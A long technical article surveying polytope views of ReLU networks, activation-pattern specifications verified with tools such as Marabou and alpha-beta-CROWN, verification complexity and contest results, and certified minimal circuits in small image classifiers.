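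Gamba and colleagues also widened ResNet18 step by step. The number of regions kept growing, but once the network was large enough to fit its training data perfectly, the bending decreased. They infer that neighbouring regions become more alike in very large networks. This supports the premise, at least on paths near the training data, but it counts against the simpler measure, because two activation patterns can differ in many neurons while their maps barely differ.

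### Clusters with a single meaning

Black and colleagues made three predictions from their proposal. One was that a direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several regions with one meaning each. To find such regions, they collected activations from InceptionV1 and from the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small and clustered them with HDBSCAN, which groups densely packed points and leaves out the rest. They looked at the inputs in each cluster and judged that most clusters had a single meaning, such as a type of animal, DNA strings or a particular emotional state.

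Black and colleagues repeated the clustering with activation patterns, and the clusters still made sense. In GPT-2 Small, one cluster contained references to figures and tables, another decimal points, and another spans of time. They call this mildly surprising, since a pattern discards the sizes of the activations. But a pattern confines the activation vector to one polytope, so it retains a good deal of information about the activations.

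The activation clusters are weak evidence for polytopes in particular, because any network that computes a fairly smooth function treats sufficiently similar activations alike. Black and colleagues give this as the reason that nearest-neighbour search works. A reader proposed a sharper test, which would take one direction with several meanings, cluster the examples only by their position along it, and check whether each cluster has one meaning. Sharkey confirmed that the clusters in the paper came from whole activation vectors instead.

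Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a small set of non-negative vectors, to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. They compared each direction with the examples in their pattern clusters and found that the directions were also largely monosemantic, even though single neurons were not. The same held in InceptionV1. Some directions therefore keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, which is unexpected under a strong version of the polytope view.

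### More boundaries between classes

They next predicted that boundaries would be denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. Networks use ReLU to remove interference between features and to separate classes that a linear map could not. Both require boundaries between the things the network has to tell apart.

For pairs of images, Black and colleagues counted the neurons whose state differed and divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was lower for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant (t = −14.7 in Welch's t-test, which compares two averages). The untrained network did not show this difference, so it comes from training. The difference also grew towards the output, which makes sense if early layers mostly represent lines and curves that reveal little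 about the class.

Some of this difference may come from how density was measured. If the boundaries were random hyperplanes through the origin, unrelated to any class, the number separating two vectors would be proportional to the angle θ between them. The distance between two vectors of length ℓ is 2ℓ sin(θ/2), which grows more slowly than the angle, so the measured density would be about 11 per cent higher for vectors at right angles than for nearly parallel ones. If training gives images of the same class more similar activations, as one would expect near the output, this effect could produce a difference in the observed direction even with randomly placed boundaries.

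Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They moved gradually from one image's activations to another's, estimating the local density at each step from 150 random nearby points. In an early layer, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed often. But they describe this trend as relatively weak, and the curve flattened in later layers. This supports some connection between boundaries and classes, but not one strong enough to locate a class from the boundaries alone.

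### Class changes without boundaries

The last prediction was about the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. Black and colleagues expected that, as they scaled an activation vector, the predicted class would tend to change where the vector crossed many boundaries. This was only partly true. In InceptionV1, boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and the origin, as if a shell surrounded the origin. The shell also appeared along random noise directions, but not in the untrained network. When they scaled the vector up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class kept changing. They conclude that dense boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range.

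The constants in the affine maps help explain this. There are finitely many polytopes and each is convex, so a ray from the origin crosses only finitely many walls. Beyond the last wall, every class score is a straight-line function of the scale, and two lines with different constants can still cross. Black and colleagues similarly suggest that large activations can move a long way even when the map hardly changes.

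The predicted class can change even while an activation vector stays inside one polytope. A proof that the class stays the same therefore also needs an inequality for each rival class, like the ones that Woods, Ryan and Alexander add to their explanations.

### Regions larger than polytopes

Later experiments found regions in language models that look more like the proposed groups. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activation vectors that two prompts produce after the first layer. They moved in small steps along the straight line between the vectors, ran the rest of the model from each point, and measured how much the final activations changed. When the prompts differed only in their last word, "very" or "in", the final activations barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. When the last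 words were similar in meaning, "mist" and "dust", the final activations changed steadily. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and models with random weights had none.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. In the model Qwen2-0.5B, a typical path crossed only one sharp boundary between these regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. The gates are smooth, so a sign change only roughly corresponds to crossing a polytope wall. Even so, it seems that most walls make no visible difference to the output and that a useful group would have to contain a huge number of polytopes.

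It is less clear that stable regions correspond to meanings. Among random pairs of text fragments, the pairs with the gentlest changes in output ended in the same token, even when the rest of the text was unrelated, while the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. The regions may therefore correspond mostly to the last token, at least this early in the model. They also lack the exact boundaries that make polytopes attractive for proofs, because Janiak and colleagues identify them by measuring outputs rather than by solving inequalities.

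Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes the same problem with straight lines in its post *the world inside neural networks*. In a model that represents a car's position, some straight paths between the activations for two positions pass through areas where the model's output is garbled. Both results are evidence against treating every direction as meaningful everywhere, but neither favors polytopes over other alternatives.

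Polytopes also depend on how a network was trained. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) found that different optimisation techniques produced completely different regions in networks with similar accuracy. Individual polytopes evidently depend on more than the task, though larger groups of them might still match between such networks.

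Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, extended these measurements to self-supervised training, in which a network has no labels and learns, among other things, to give altered copies of the same image similar representations. They counted regions on a flat slice through three images of different classes. The table compares an ordinary classifier with two self-supervised methods: SimCLR, which also pushes the representations of different images apart, and SimSiam, which doesn't.

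| Method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl describe the accuracies as comparable, although SimCLR's is more than four points below the classifier's on both datasets. Their closest comparison is on MNIST, where a method that uses labels needed about 7,200 regions to reach roughly SimCLR's accuracy. They suggest that when the network learns to treat two copies of an image alike, the copies come to share activation patterns and regions merge.

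They also removed the part of SimSiam that prevents the network from giving every image the same representation. After about 150 training steps, only about 5 per cent of the original regions remained. The spread of the representations, the usual measure for detecting this problem, began to shrink gradually only around step 400.

This fits the idea that networks remove boundaries between inputs they treat as the same. But the number of regions doesn't reliably indicate what a network has learned. On MNIST, MoCo, another self-supervised method, had twice as many regions as SimCLR and an accuracy of only 66.4 per cent. The counts also come from two-dimensional slices, and they don't show whether any region corresponds to a digit, a stroke or anything else.

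### The missing decomposition

The proposal's biggest weakness, which Black and colleagues state themselves, is that polytopes don't yet break a representation into features that people can understand separately. Clustering assigns each activation vector to at most one cluster. If ten yes-or-no properties vary independently, ten directions can describe every case, but clustering may need a separate cluster for each of the 1,024 combinations. Nothing about the clusters shows which ones share a property.

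A reader illustrated this with a photo of a duck. If "taken on a sunny day" is a direction, we can add it to the representation of the duck to get a duck on a sunny day. It isn't obvious what the equivalent operation would be for groups of polytopes. Sharkey replied that this was one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. He added that a region with a single meaning at one level, such as "duck on a sunny day", may combine several features at a lower level.

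One possible remedy is to look for structure in the activation patterns. Some neurons might each be in the same state for most of the photos of sunny days, and one could set them to those states for the duck. Black and colleagues similarly propose describing each pattern as a combination of a few parts from a large dictionary. Sharkey expected the parts to interfere with each other, because one neuron can belong to several of them. Flipping some neurons may also create a pattern that no input produces.

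Without a decomposition into features, a proof about one combination of features doesn't carry over to another. A proof about sunny photos of ducks covers only the polytopes those photos fall into, so sunny photos of boats need another proof. If features could be understood separately, one might prove something about "sunny" once and reuse it, provided the interference between features was small enough to bound.

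Stable regions and region counts don't supply such features either. Sharkey himself later tried breaking up the network's parameters instead of its activations, an approach he describes in a podcast interview, AXRP's *41* (2025). The parameters are the same in every polytope, so a part found this way need not belong to any one region.

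## Activation patterns as checkable definitions of a class

A partial activation pattern groups polytopes by an exact rule. It requires some neurons to be on and others off, and leaves the rest free. The inputs that meet these requirements form a union of polytopes, one for each combination of states that the free neurons can take. Such a pattern can serve as the input condition of a specification, under which every input that matches the pattern must get a certain label.

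The union need not be convex. In the earlier example with the neurons h1, h2 and g, suppose a pattern requires only that g is off. The points (¼, 0) and (1, ½) both follow it. The point halfway between them, (5/8, ¼), doesn't, because y is ¾ there and g is on wherever y exceeds ½. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues proved in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the region is convex if the pattern also fixes every neuron that feeds into the ones it fixes.

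### Patterns learned from one layer

People rarely write specifications for trained networks, so Gopinath and colleagues sought to infer them from the network itself. They began with one input and recorded the state of every neuron. They then dropped as many neurons from this pattern as they could, starting from the last layer, while the verifier Reluplex could still prove that every input matching the remaining pattern gets the same label. The matching inputs form one convex region, which is often tiny. In a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons, some patterns matched thousands of the 60,000 training images, but others matched only one or two.

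They used patterns within one hidden layer to group inputs that look different but that the network treats alike. They ran the network on many inputs and trained a decision tree to predict the label from the on/off states of that layer's neurons. Each path through the tree is a partial pattern. They discarded the paths that led to more than one label and gave the others to the verifier. If it found a counterexample, they fixed the states of more neurons and tried again.

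They tested this on a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The network has six layers of 50 neurons. For the advice "clear of conflict", the tree found a pattern in the fifth layer that 109,417 of their 384,221 inputs follow. Reluplex could not prove this pattern, so they proved a stricter one that constrains 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

A pattern in the middle of a network can also divide a hard proof into two easier ones. One shows that every input in some region follows the pattern, and the other shows that the pattern guarantees the output. This reduced one ACAS Xu proof from 31 minutes to 7. Reluplex had failed to finish another proof within 12 hours. No single pattern covered the input region for that proof, so the region was split further, and the longest of the parallel jobs took 2 hours 10 minutes.

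The saving depends on the network. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that a related method, which reuses proofs about a middle layer for many queries, is unlikely to save time if the queries leave too many different neurons undecided.

### One pattern for a whole class

The usual specification for an image classifier covers only a small ball, the images within ε of a known one. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that such balls almost never contain a new image. The closest two MNIST images of the same digit are much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification contest. Larger balls soon include altered images that the network misclassifies. For one training image of a 1, the network labels an altered copy at a distance of 0.2 as an 8, and the nearest test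 image is further away than that. A ball that reached the test image would also contain the altered copy, so no verifier could prove that the network classifies the whole ball correctly.

They therefore define a class by a pattern, with a set A of neurons that must be on and a set D that must be off. To find the pattern, they run the network on all training images with the class's label and count how often each neuron is on. A neuron goes into A if it is on for at least a share δ of the images, and into D if it is on for at most 1 − δ. All other neurons are free to be on or off. In a toy network with six neurons, eight of the ten points in one class gave the states on, off, off, on, off, on. The other two differed only in the second neuron, so the pattern leaves that neuron free and fixes the other five.

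Lowering the threshold δ makes the pattern stricter, because more neurons qualify and the region shrinks. The rule applies to each neuron separately. At δ = 0.99, each fixed neuron may have the wrong state for up to 1 per cent of the training images, and these images can differ from neuron to neuron. With hundreds of fixed neurons, far more than 1 per cent of the images may fail to match the pattern in at least one neuron, so Geng and colleagues describe the rule as approximate.

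Write Rᵢ for the set of all inputs that follow the pattern for label i, and Fᵢ(x) for the network's score for that label. They check three properties:

- No input follows the patterns of two labels, so Rᵢ and Rⱼ do not overlap.
- Every input that follows a pattern gets its label, so Fᵢ(x) > Fⱼ(x) for every x in Rᵢ and every other label j.
- The same inequality holds for every x that lies both in Rᵢ and within ε of a given image.

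Two patterns cannot overlap if one requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. Otherwise, checking for overlap takes a verifier. Patterns that guarantee different labels also cannot overlap, because one input cannot get two labels. However, disjoint patterns can still contain wrongly labelled inputs.

### What the patterns covered on MNIST

Geng and colleagues used fully connected MNIST networks from the contest, with four or six layers of 256 neurons. The table shows how many test images follow each digit's pattern. The last column counts images of other digits that follow that pattern at δ = 0.99.

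| Digit | Test images | Follow at δ = 1.0 | Follow at δ = 0.99 | Coverage at 0.99 | Other digits at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 967 | 775 | 79% | 1 |
| 1 | 1,135 | 1,124 | 959 | 84% | 0 |
| 2 | 1,032 | 997 | 792 | 77% | 4 |
| 3 | 1,010 | 980 | 787 | 78% | 2 |
| 4 | 982 | 959 | 766 | 78% | 3 |
| 5 | 892 | 874 | 677 | 76% | 1 |
| 6 | 958 | 937 | 726 | 76% | 4 |
| 7 | 1,028 | 1,003 | 809 | 79% | 2 |
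| 8 | 974 | 941 | 696 | 71% | 3 |
| 9 | 1,009 | 967 | 828 | 82% | 4 |

For digit 1 at δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved the second property against all nine other labels over the entire input space, so the network gives the label 1 to every possible image that follows the pattern. The pattern covers 84 per cent of the test images of that digit, whereas balls around the training images cover none. They call the pattern a candidate "machine-checkable definition of digit 1", although the proof concerns only the label that the network gives.

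They report this full proof only for digit 1, so the other coverage figures are counts of images, not of guaranteed labels. For digit 9, another of their experiments rules out the proof by refuting the second property with a single counterexample. Within 0.3 of one image of a 9, the verifier found an input that follows the pattern for 9 at δ = 0.99, but the network does not score that input higher for 9 than for 4.

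They proved that no two patterns overlap at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1.0, they could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits, although the patterns cover 97 per cent of the test images. The drawback of stricter patterns is lower coverage, which over all digits falls from 78 per cent at δ = 0.99 to 29 per cent at 0.95 and 8 per cent at 0.90.

Combining a pattern with a ball gives a weaker statement that is easier to prove. For seven contest images, the plain ball was known to contain a counterexample. With the patterns added at δ = 0.99, the weaker statement was proved for all seven at ε = 0.05 and for all but the image of a 9 at ε = 0.3.

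### Where the CIFAR-10 proofs failed

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Geng and colleagues used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs. No pattern exists for this network at δ = 1.0. They again chose seven images with known counterexamples and checked each against only one other label. The table lists the thresholds at which the proof succeeded.

| Image | Rival label | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.024 | ε = 0.12 |
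|---|---|---|---|---|
| ship | truck | 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95, 0.9 |
| frog | horse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| aeroplane | car | 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 | none |
| car | bird | none | none | none |
| truck | aeroplane | 0.95, 0.9 | none | none |
| horse | ship | 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95, 0.9 |
| cat | deer | 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 | none |

Verification failed for the car in every setting and for the truck at every radius except the smallest. At ε = 0.12, it also failed for the aeroplane and the cat, so even the strictest patterns gave proofs for only three of the seven images. For the ship and the horse, the verifier ran out of time at the middle radius with δ = 0.95, but the proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one.

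The successes are also weaker than they look. On MNIST, only 8 per cent of the test images followed the patterns at a threshold of 0.9, and the paper gives no such figure for CIFAR-10. The third property also doesn't require the image at the centre of the ball to follow the pattern, so it is vacuously true if no input in the ball does.

### How a verifier answers the query

For these checks, Geng and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, which represents the network as linear constraints plus one ReLU constraint per neuron. If the pattern fixes a neuron's state, that neuron needs only linear constraints, as it would inside a single polytope. Only the neurons that the pattern leaves free still need ReLU constraints.

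The verifier can remove the remaining nonlinearity by *case splitting*. It picks a free neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate problems, each with one more linear constraint. Once every neuron is fixed, a linear program decides the case. With k free neurons there are up to 2ᵏ cases, so a practical verifier needs a way to decide many of them at once.

It does this by replacing each undecided ReLU with linear bounds. Suppose earlier bounds show that a neuron's value z before the ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron's state is already settled, and Das and colleagues call the neuron stable. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, and the verifier can use

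αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. By substituting such lines from the output back to the input, the verifier gets a linear bound on the output, which it can maximise over a box immediately. The bound is sound, but every unstable neuron loosens it.

The two-neuron network shows how the two methods work together. Bounding each neuron separately gave h1 + h2 ≤ 2, but the exact maximum is 1. Each neuron has z between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ½, which is at most 1½. This bound is tighter than 2 but still too loose to prove that h1 + h2 ≤ 1.

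We split on h1. If h1 is off, the sum is at most (x1 + x2)/2, which is at most 1, so this case is proved. If h1 is on, the bound is still 1½, so we split again on h2. The sum is 2x1 − 1 if both neurons are on and x1 − x2 if only h1 is on, and neither exceeds 1. The proof needs three cases instead of four, and the saving can be much greater in larger networks.

This combination is called branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 contest run it on graphics processors, which can bound many cases in parallel. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also tunes the slopes α to make the bounds as tight as possible. When a network has only a few inputs, some tools split the input region instead of the neurons.

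### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a property of a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Encoding a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network shows why. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. Ladner and colleagues describe a contest benchmark that uses such an encoding, and the following version has the same size.

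Each variable has an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The clause above is represented by the neuron ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these neurons over all clauses, so y₁ ≥ 1 means that every clause is true.

Inputs such as ½ could satisfy y₁ ≥ 1 without representing a truth assignment. The condition y₂ ≤ 0 excludes them, where y₂ is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some input then gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. The network needs only one hidden layer, with one neuron for each clause and two for each variable.

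A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. If someone supplies the activation pattern of a counterexample, one linear program can confirm that the counterexample exists. The problem is in NP, so it is no harder than 3-SAT, up to a polynomial-time translation.

The theorem rules out a method that is fast for all networks, assuming that P ≠ NP. It doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, since training doesn't normally produce encodings of logic puzzles. The 186 standard ACAS Xu queries originally took seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

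The theorem also does not explain every practical difficulty. One contest benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty of a query therefore depends on the weights as well as the function. A network trained with verification in mind can be much easier to verify than another that behaves almost identically.

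### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The contest is the best guide to the present scale of verification. Kaulen and colleagues reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track. In that track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its makers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

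Verifiers can now handle image classifiers with a few million parameters, as long as the region is small. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances, 127 of them with proofs. The benchmark's organisers had already removed the easiest cases.

Parameter count alone can be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The same tool solved 20 of 21 instances on image generators with up to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs vary, but 38 of 60 on a benchmark that deliberately includes hard queries about classifiers trained to be verifiable. The largest network in the main track is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its queries let only one pixel change.

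The contest's transformers are image classifiers with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters, far smaller than any language model. Their makers also replaced layer normalisation with something easier to verify. Each contest query allows every pixel to change by at most 1/255. A pattern query like the one for digit 1 ranges over the entire input space, so verifiers may be unable to answer it even for a network they handle well in small balls around an input. Such a query is feasible mainly because the pattern fixes so many neurons.

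### Removing neurons that a proof does not need

The mining rule fixes every neuron that behaves consistently on a class, whether or not the proof needs it. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for a *minimal* pattern, where freeing any fixed neuron would break the proof. Such a pattern covers more inputs and better indicates which neurons matter for the label.

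Their most thorough method, Coarsen, starts from the mined pattern and frees one neuron at a time. If the verifier can still prove the property, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, Coarsen fixes it again. One pass is enough because freeing more neurons only enlarges the region, so any counterexample found earlier would still be in it. The resulting pattern is minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible, because freeing the neurons in a different order can produce a different minimal pattern.

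This takes one verifier call per fixed neuron, so they also tried two shortcuts. StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons at once and keeps the change if the proof still holds. OptAdvPrune first uses standard attacks to produce images that the network mislabels. Each such image must violate a valid pattern in at least one neuron, so OptAdvPrune keeps the neurons where an image's activations differ from the pattern, and calls the verifier only at the end. The table gives their results for the MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons.

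| Digit | Method | Neurons fixed | Test images covered | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mined at δ = 0.99 | 751 | 71.5% | 1 |
| 0 | Coarsen | 480 | 98.8% | 751 |
| 0 | StochCoarsen | 532 | 93.0% | 33 |
| 0 | OptAdvPrune | 618 | 81.3% | 15 |
| 1 | mined at δ = 0.99 | 745 | 70.1% | 1 |
| 1 | Coarsen | 491 | 98.6% | 745 |
| 1 | StochCoarsen | 559 | 93.7% | 27 |
| 1 | OptAdvPrune | 630 | 85.5% | 18 |

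For digit 1, the minimal pattern still passes the verifier and covers almost as many test images as the pattern at δ = 1.0 did in the 2022 experiments. Choosing neurons by whether they are necessary for the proof evidently works much better than choosing them by how consistent they are. But the gain over the earlier work is hard to measure exactly, because the mined pattern for digit 1 covers 70 per cent of the test images here and covered 84 per cent in 2022, with the same threshold and the same kind of network.

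A "minimal" pattern may still include neurons the proof doesn't need, because a neuron stays fixed if its verifier call runs for more than five minutes. Geng and colleagues also accept a pattern that guarantees its label only inside a ball, so an accepted pattern doesn't always come with a proof over the whole input space.

A minimal pattern has wider coverage but gives the verifier more work. For digit 1, the mined pattern leaves 279 of the network's 1,024 neurons free, and the minimal one leaves 533. This multiplies the number of conceivable cases by 2²⁵⁴, although the verifier can use bounds to settle most of them together.

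Geng and colleagues concede that verifying these patterns is currently impossible for larger networks. For VGG-19, a photograph classifier, they estimated patterns over the 8,192 neurons of its fully connected layers but proved nothing about them. On average, a pattern covered about 40 per cent of the training images of its class. They then chose images that followed their patterns and used standard attacks to make 100 misclassified variants of each. None of the variants followed the original image's pattern. But the attacks were designed only to change the label, and a real counterexample would also have to follow the pattern.

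## Circuits with guarantees over whole regions of input

A circuit is a part of the network, unlike an activation pattern, which defines a set of inputs. To prove that a circuit matches its network over a region, a verifier has to compare the two on every input in that region. Hadad and colleagues expressed this comparison as an ordinary verification query and used it to search for circuits that pass.

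### Robustness to inputs and to patching

Write f_G(z) for the full network's output on input z, C for a circuit, and C̄ for the components outside it. While the circuit runs, the components in C̄ take values from a list α, and f_C(z | C̄ = α) is the resulting output. Let Z be a region of inputs, such as a union of small balls around a few chosen examples. A circuit is *input-robust* if, for one fixed α and a tolerance δ,

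‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

The second guarantee holds the input fixed and varies the patched values. Let H(Z) be the set of all lists of activations that inputs in Z produce in the components outside the circuit. A circuit is *patching-robust* if, for every chosen example x,

‖f_C(x | C̄ = α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H(Z).

This answers the complaint that zeros are arbitrary, because every α comes from running the network on some input in the region.

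The two-neuron network from earlier, y = 2h1 − h2, shows how much the two guarantees can differ. Suppose the circuit keeps h1 and sets h2 to zero. It then outputs 2h1, which differs from the network's output by h2. At the input (0.9, 0.3), h2 is 0.2, so the circuit passes a test at that single input with tolerance δ = 0.25. If each coordinate can move by 0.05, h2 can reach 0.3, so the circuit is not input-robust at that tolerance.

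The same circuit is patching-robust even with δ = 0.1. Inputs in the ball give h2 values between 0.1 and 0.3, and replacing the true 0.2 with any of these changes the output by at most 0.1. The patched values are close enough to the true one to supply most of h2's contribution. If we shrank the ball to a point, patching would change nothing, and even an empty circuit would pass. Hadad and colleagues found a similar case, in which one search removed every component. A small patching-robust circuit may therefore leave out components that contribute a lot to the output but hardly vary within the ball.

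### Network and circuit in one query

Verifiers work on a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine a copy of the circuit with the full network. They feed both the same input and fix the components missing from the copy at α. The combined network outputs both sets of scores. The verifier then searches Z for an input where the scores differ by more than δ. If it proves that none exists, the circuit is input-robust.

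A verifier can prove a tighter bound by using the fact that both outputs are computed from the same input. In the example above, y lies between 0.8 and 1.2 over the ball, and 2h1 lies between 1.0 and 1.4. These ranges alone show only that the outputs differ by at most 0.6. A verifier that expresses both outputs in terms of the same x1 and x2 can cancel the common part and get the true maximum, 0.3.

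For patching-robustness, the two parts receive different inputs. The full network runs on some z in the region, the circuit runs on the fixed example, and extra connections copy the activations from outside the circuit in the full network to the circuit's run. Certifying both properties at once takes three parts, with one supplying the patched values, one supplying the reference output, and one serving as the circuit. The verifier must then cover every pairing of an input with a patching input, in a network up to three times the size of the original.

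In the main experiments, the distance between outputs is the difference in the score for the correct class. A circuit can pass this test and still give the wrong label, because nothing limits the other scores.

### Four kinds of minimality

Every network is a faithful circuit of itself, so a certificate is informative only if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network of six nodes. Its inputs x1 and x2 are 0 or 1, and ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The nodes are

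v1 = x2,  v2 = v3 = x1,  v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2,  v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0.

The network outputs the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x1 cancel, and so do v4 and v5, leaving x2. A circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of its nodes equals x2 for all four possible inputs.

| Kind | Requirement | Example | Why it falls short of the next kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular node breaks the circuit | all six nodes | removing v6 does no harm |
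| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | removing v2 and v3 together does no harm |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | v2, v4 | v1 alone is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v1 | |

The paper wrongly gives v1 to v5 as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. Removing any one of those five nodes changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a correct example.

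The subset-minimal circuit (v2, v4) and the smallest circuit (v1) share no nodes. Proving that a circuit needs all of its parts therefore does not rule out another, quite different circuit for the same behaviour in the same network.

### Greedy search

The basic algorithm works like Coarsen, the method for shrinking activation patterns. It starts with the whole network and, beginning with the last layer, removes each component that the circuit can do without and still be faithful. Faithful can mean that the circuit agrees with the network on samples or that a verifier has certified it. One pass over n components takes n checks. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but may take about n² checks.

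On the toy network, greedy search starts from all six nodes and can remove only v6, whatever order it tries them in. It returns five nodes when one would be enough, and further passes don't remove any more.

Adding a node to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as when v1 alone is faithful but v1 with v2 is not. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test *monotonic* if this never happens. With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, and let c be a component that only the larger circuit has. When the algorithm considered removing c, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the circuit without c was therefore faithful, so the algorithm would have removed c.

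### When faithfulness is monotonic

Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness at once, the patching region includes the input region, and the reachable activations are *closed under concatenation*. The last condition is very demanding, because whenever we combine the activations of some components on one input with those of other components on another, a single input in the region must produce the whole combination.

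Even the two-neuron network fails this condition, because h1 and h2 can each reach 1 but never both at once. In a deeper network the condition is nearly impossible to meet. For any two inputs in the region, a single input would have to produce the first layer's activations from one and the second layer's activations from the other. Because the first layer determines the second, this is possible only if the second layer has the same activations for both inputs. The second layer would therefore have to be constant throughout the region.

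The theorem is therefore useful only when the components are all in one layer and vary independently, for instance because each receives a separate part of the input. All four networks in the experiments have several layers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the circuits found in them are subset-minimal. The robustness certificates don't depend on the theorem and remain valid.

Another way to get monotonicity is to give each component a range wide enough that its value stays within the range whenever its inputs stay within theirs, and to let the patched values vary independently within these ranges. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces a free choice from its range with one particular value in that range, so it can't produce any new output. But this test would include many combinations of activations that no input produces, and it would probably lead to larger circuits.

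### A lower bound on the smallest circuit

If the test is monotonic, we can also find the smallest faithful circuit without trying every circuit. A *blocking set* is a set of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. Otherwise, removing the blocking set would leave the circuit intact, and by monotonicity the remaining network would still be faithful, contradicting the definition of a blocking set.

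A *hitting set* contains at least one member of each set in a collection. Hadad and colleagues prove that any smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit. Suppose a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains component a and at least one of b and c. The blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and any larger set containing either. The smallest hitting sets are {a, b} and {a, c}, which are also the smallest faithful circuits.

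Their algorithm tests all single components as blocking sets, then all pairs, then all triples, and computes a smallest hitting set after each round. If that set passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest circuit, and if it fails, its size is still a lower bound. In the example, the first round finds only {a}, which gives a lower bound of one, and the second round gives the right answer.

Without monotonicity, the bound can be false. In the toy XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks faithfulness, so the hitting set from the first round consists of all five. This circuit passes the test, so the algorithm returns it as the smallest, although v1 alone is enough.

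Hadad and colleagues tried the method on 50 MNIST images, with a network of 34 neurons. That network has 6,579 possible sets of one to three neurons, so they ran the queries in parallel and stopped each after 30 seconds. The circuits found by greedy search were never smaller than the bound and sometimes matched it. Because the network has more than one layer, this is experimental evidence, not proof, that the greedy circuits are close to the smallest.

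### Circuits certified on four image networks

The main experiments used α,β-CROWN on four small networks. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters and 34 neurons, including the ten outputs. In the other three networks, the components are convolutional filters, which each apply the same small pattern of weights across an image. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. TaxiNet contains synthetic runway images, from which a network estimates a number used to steer a taxiing aircraft.

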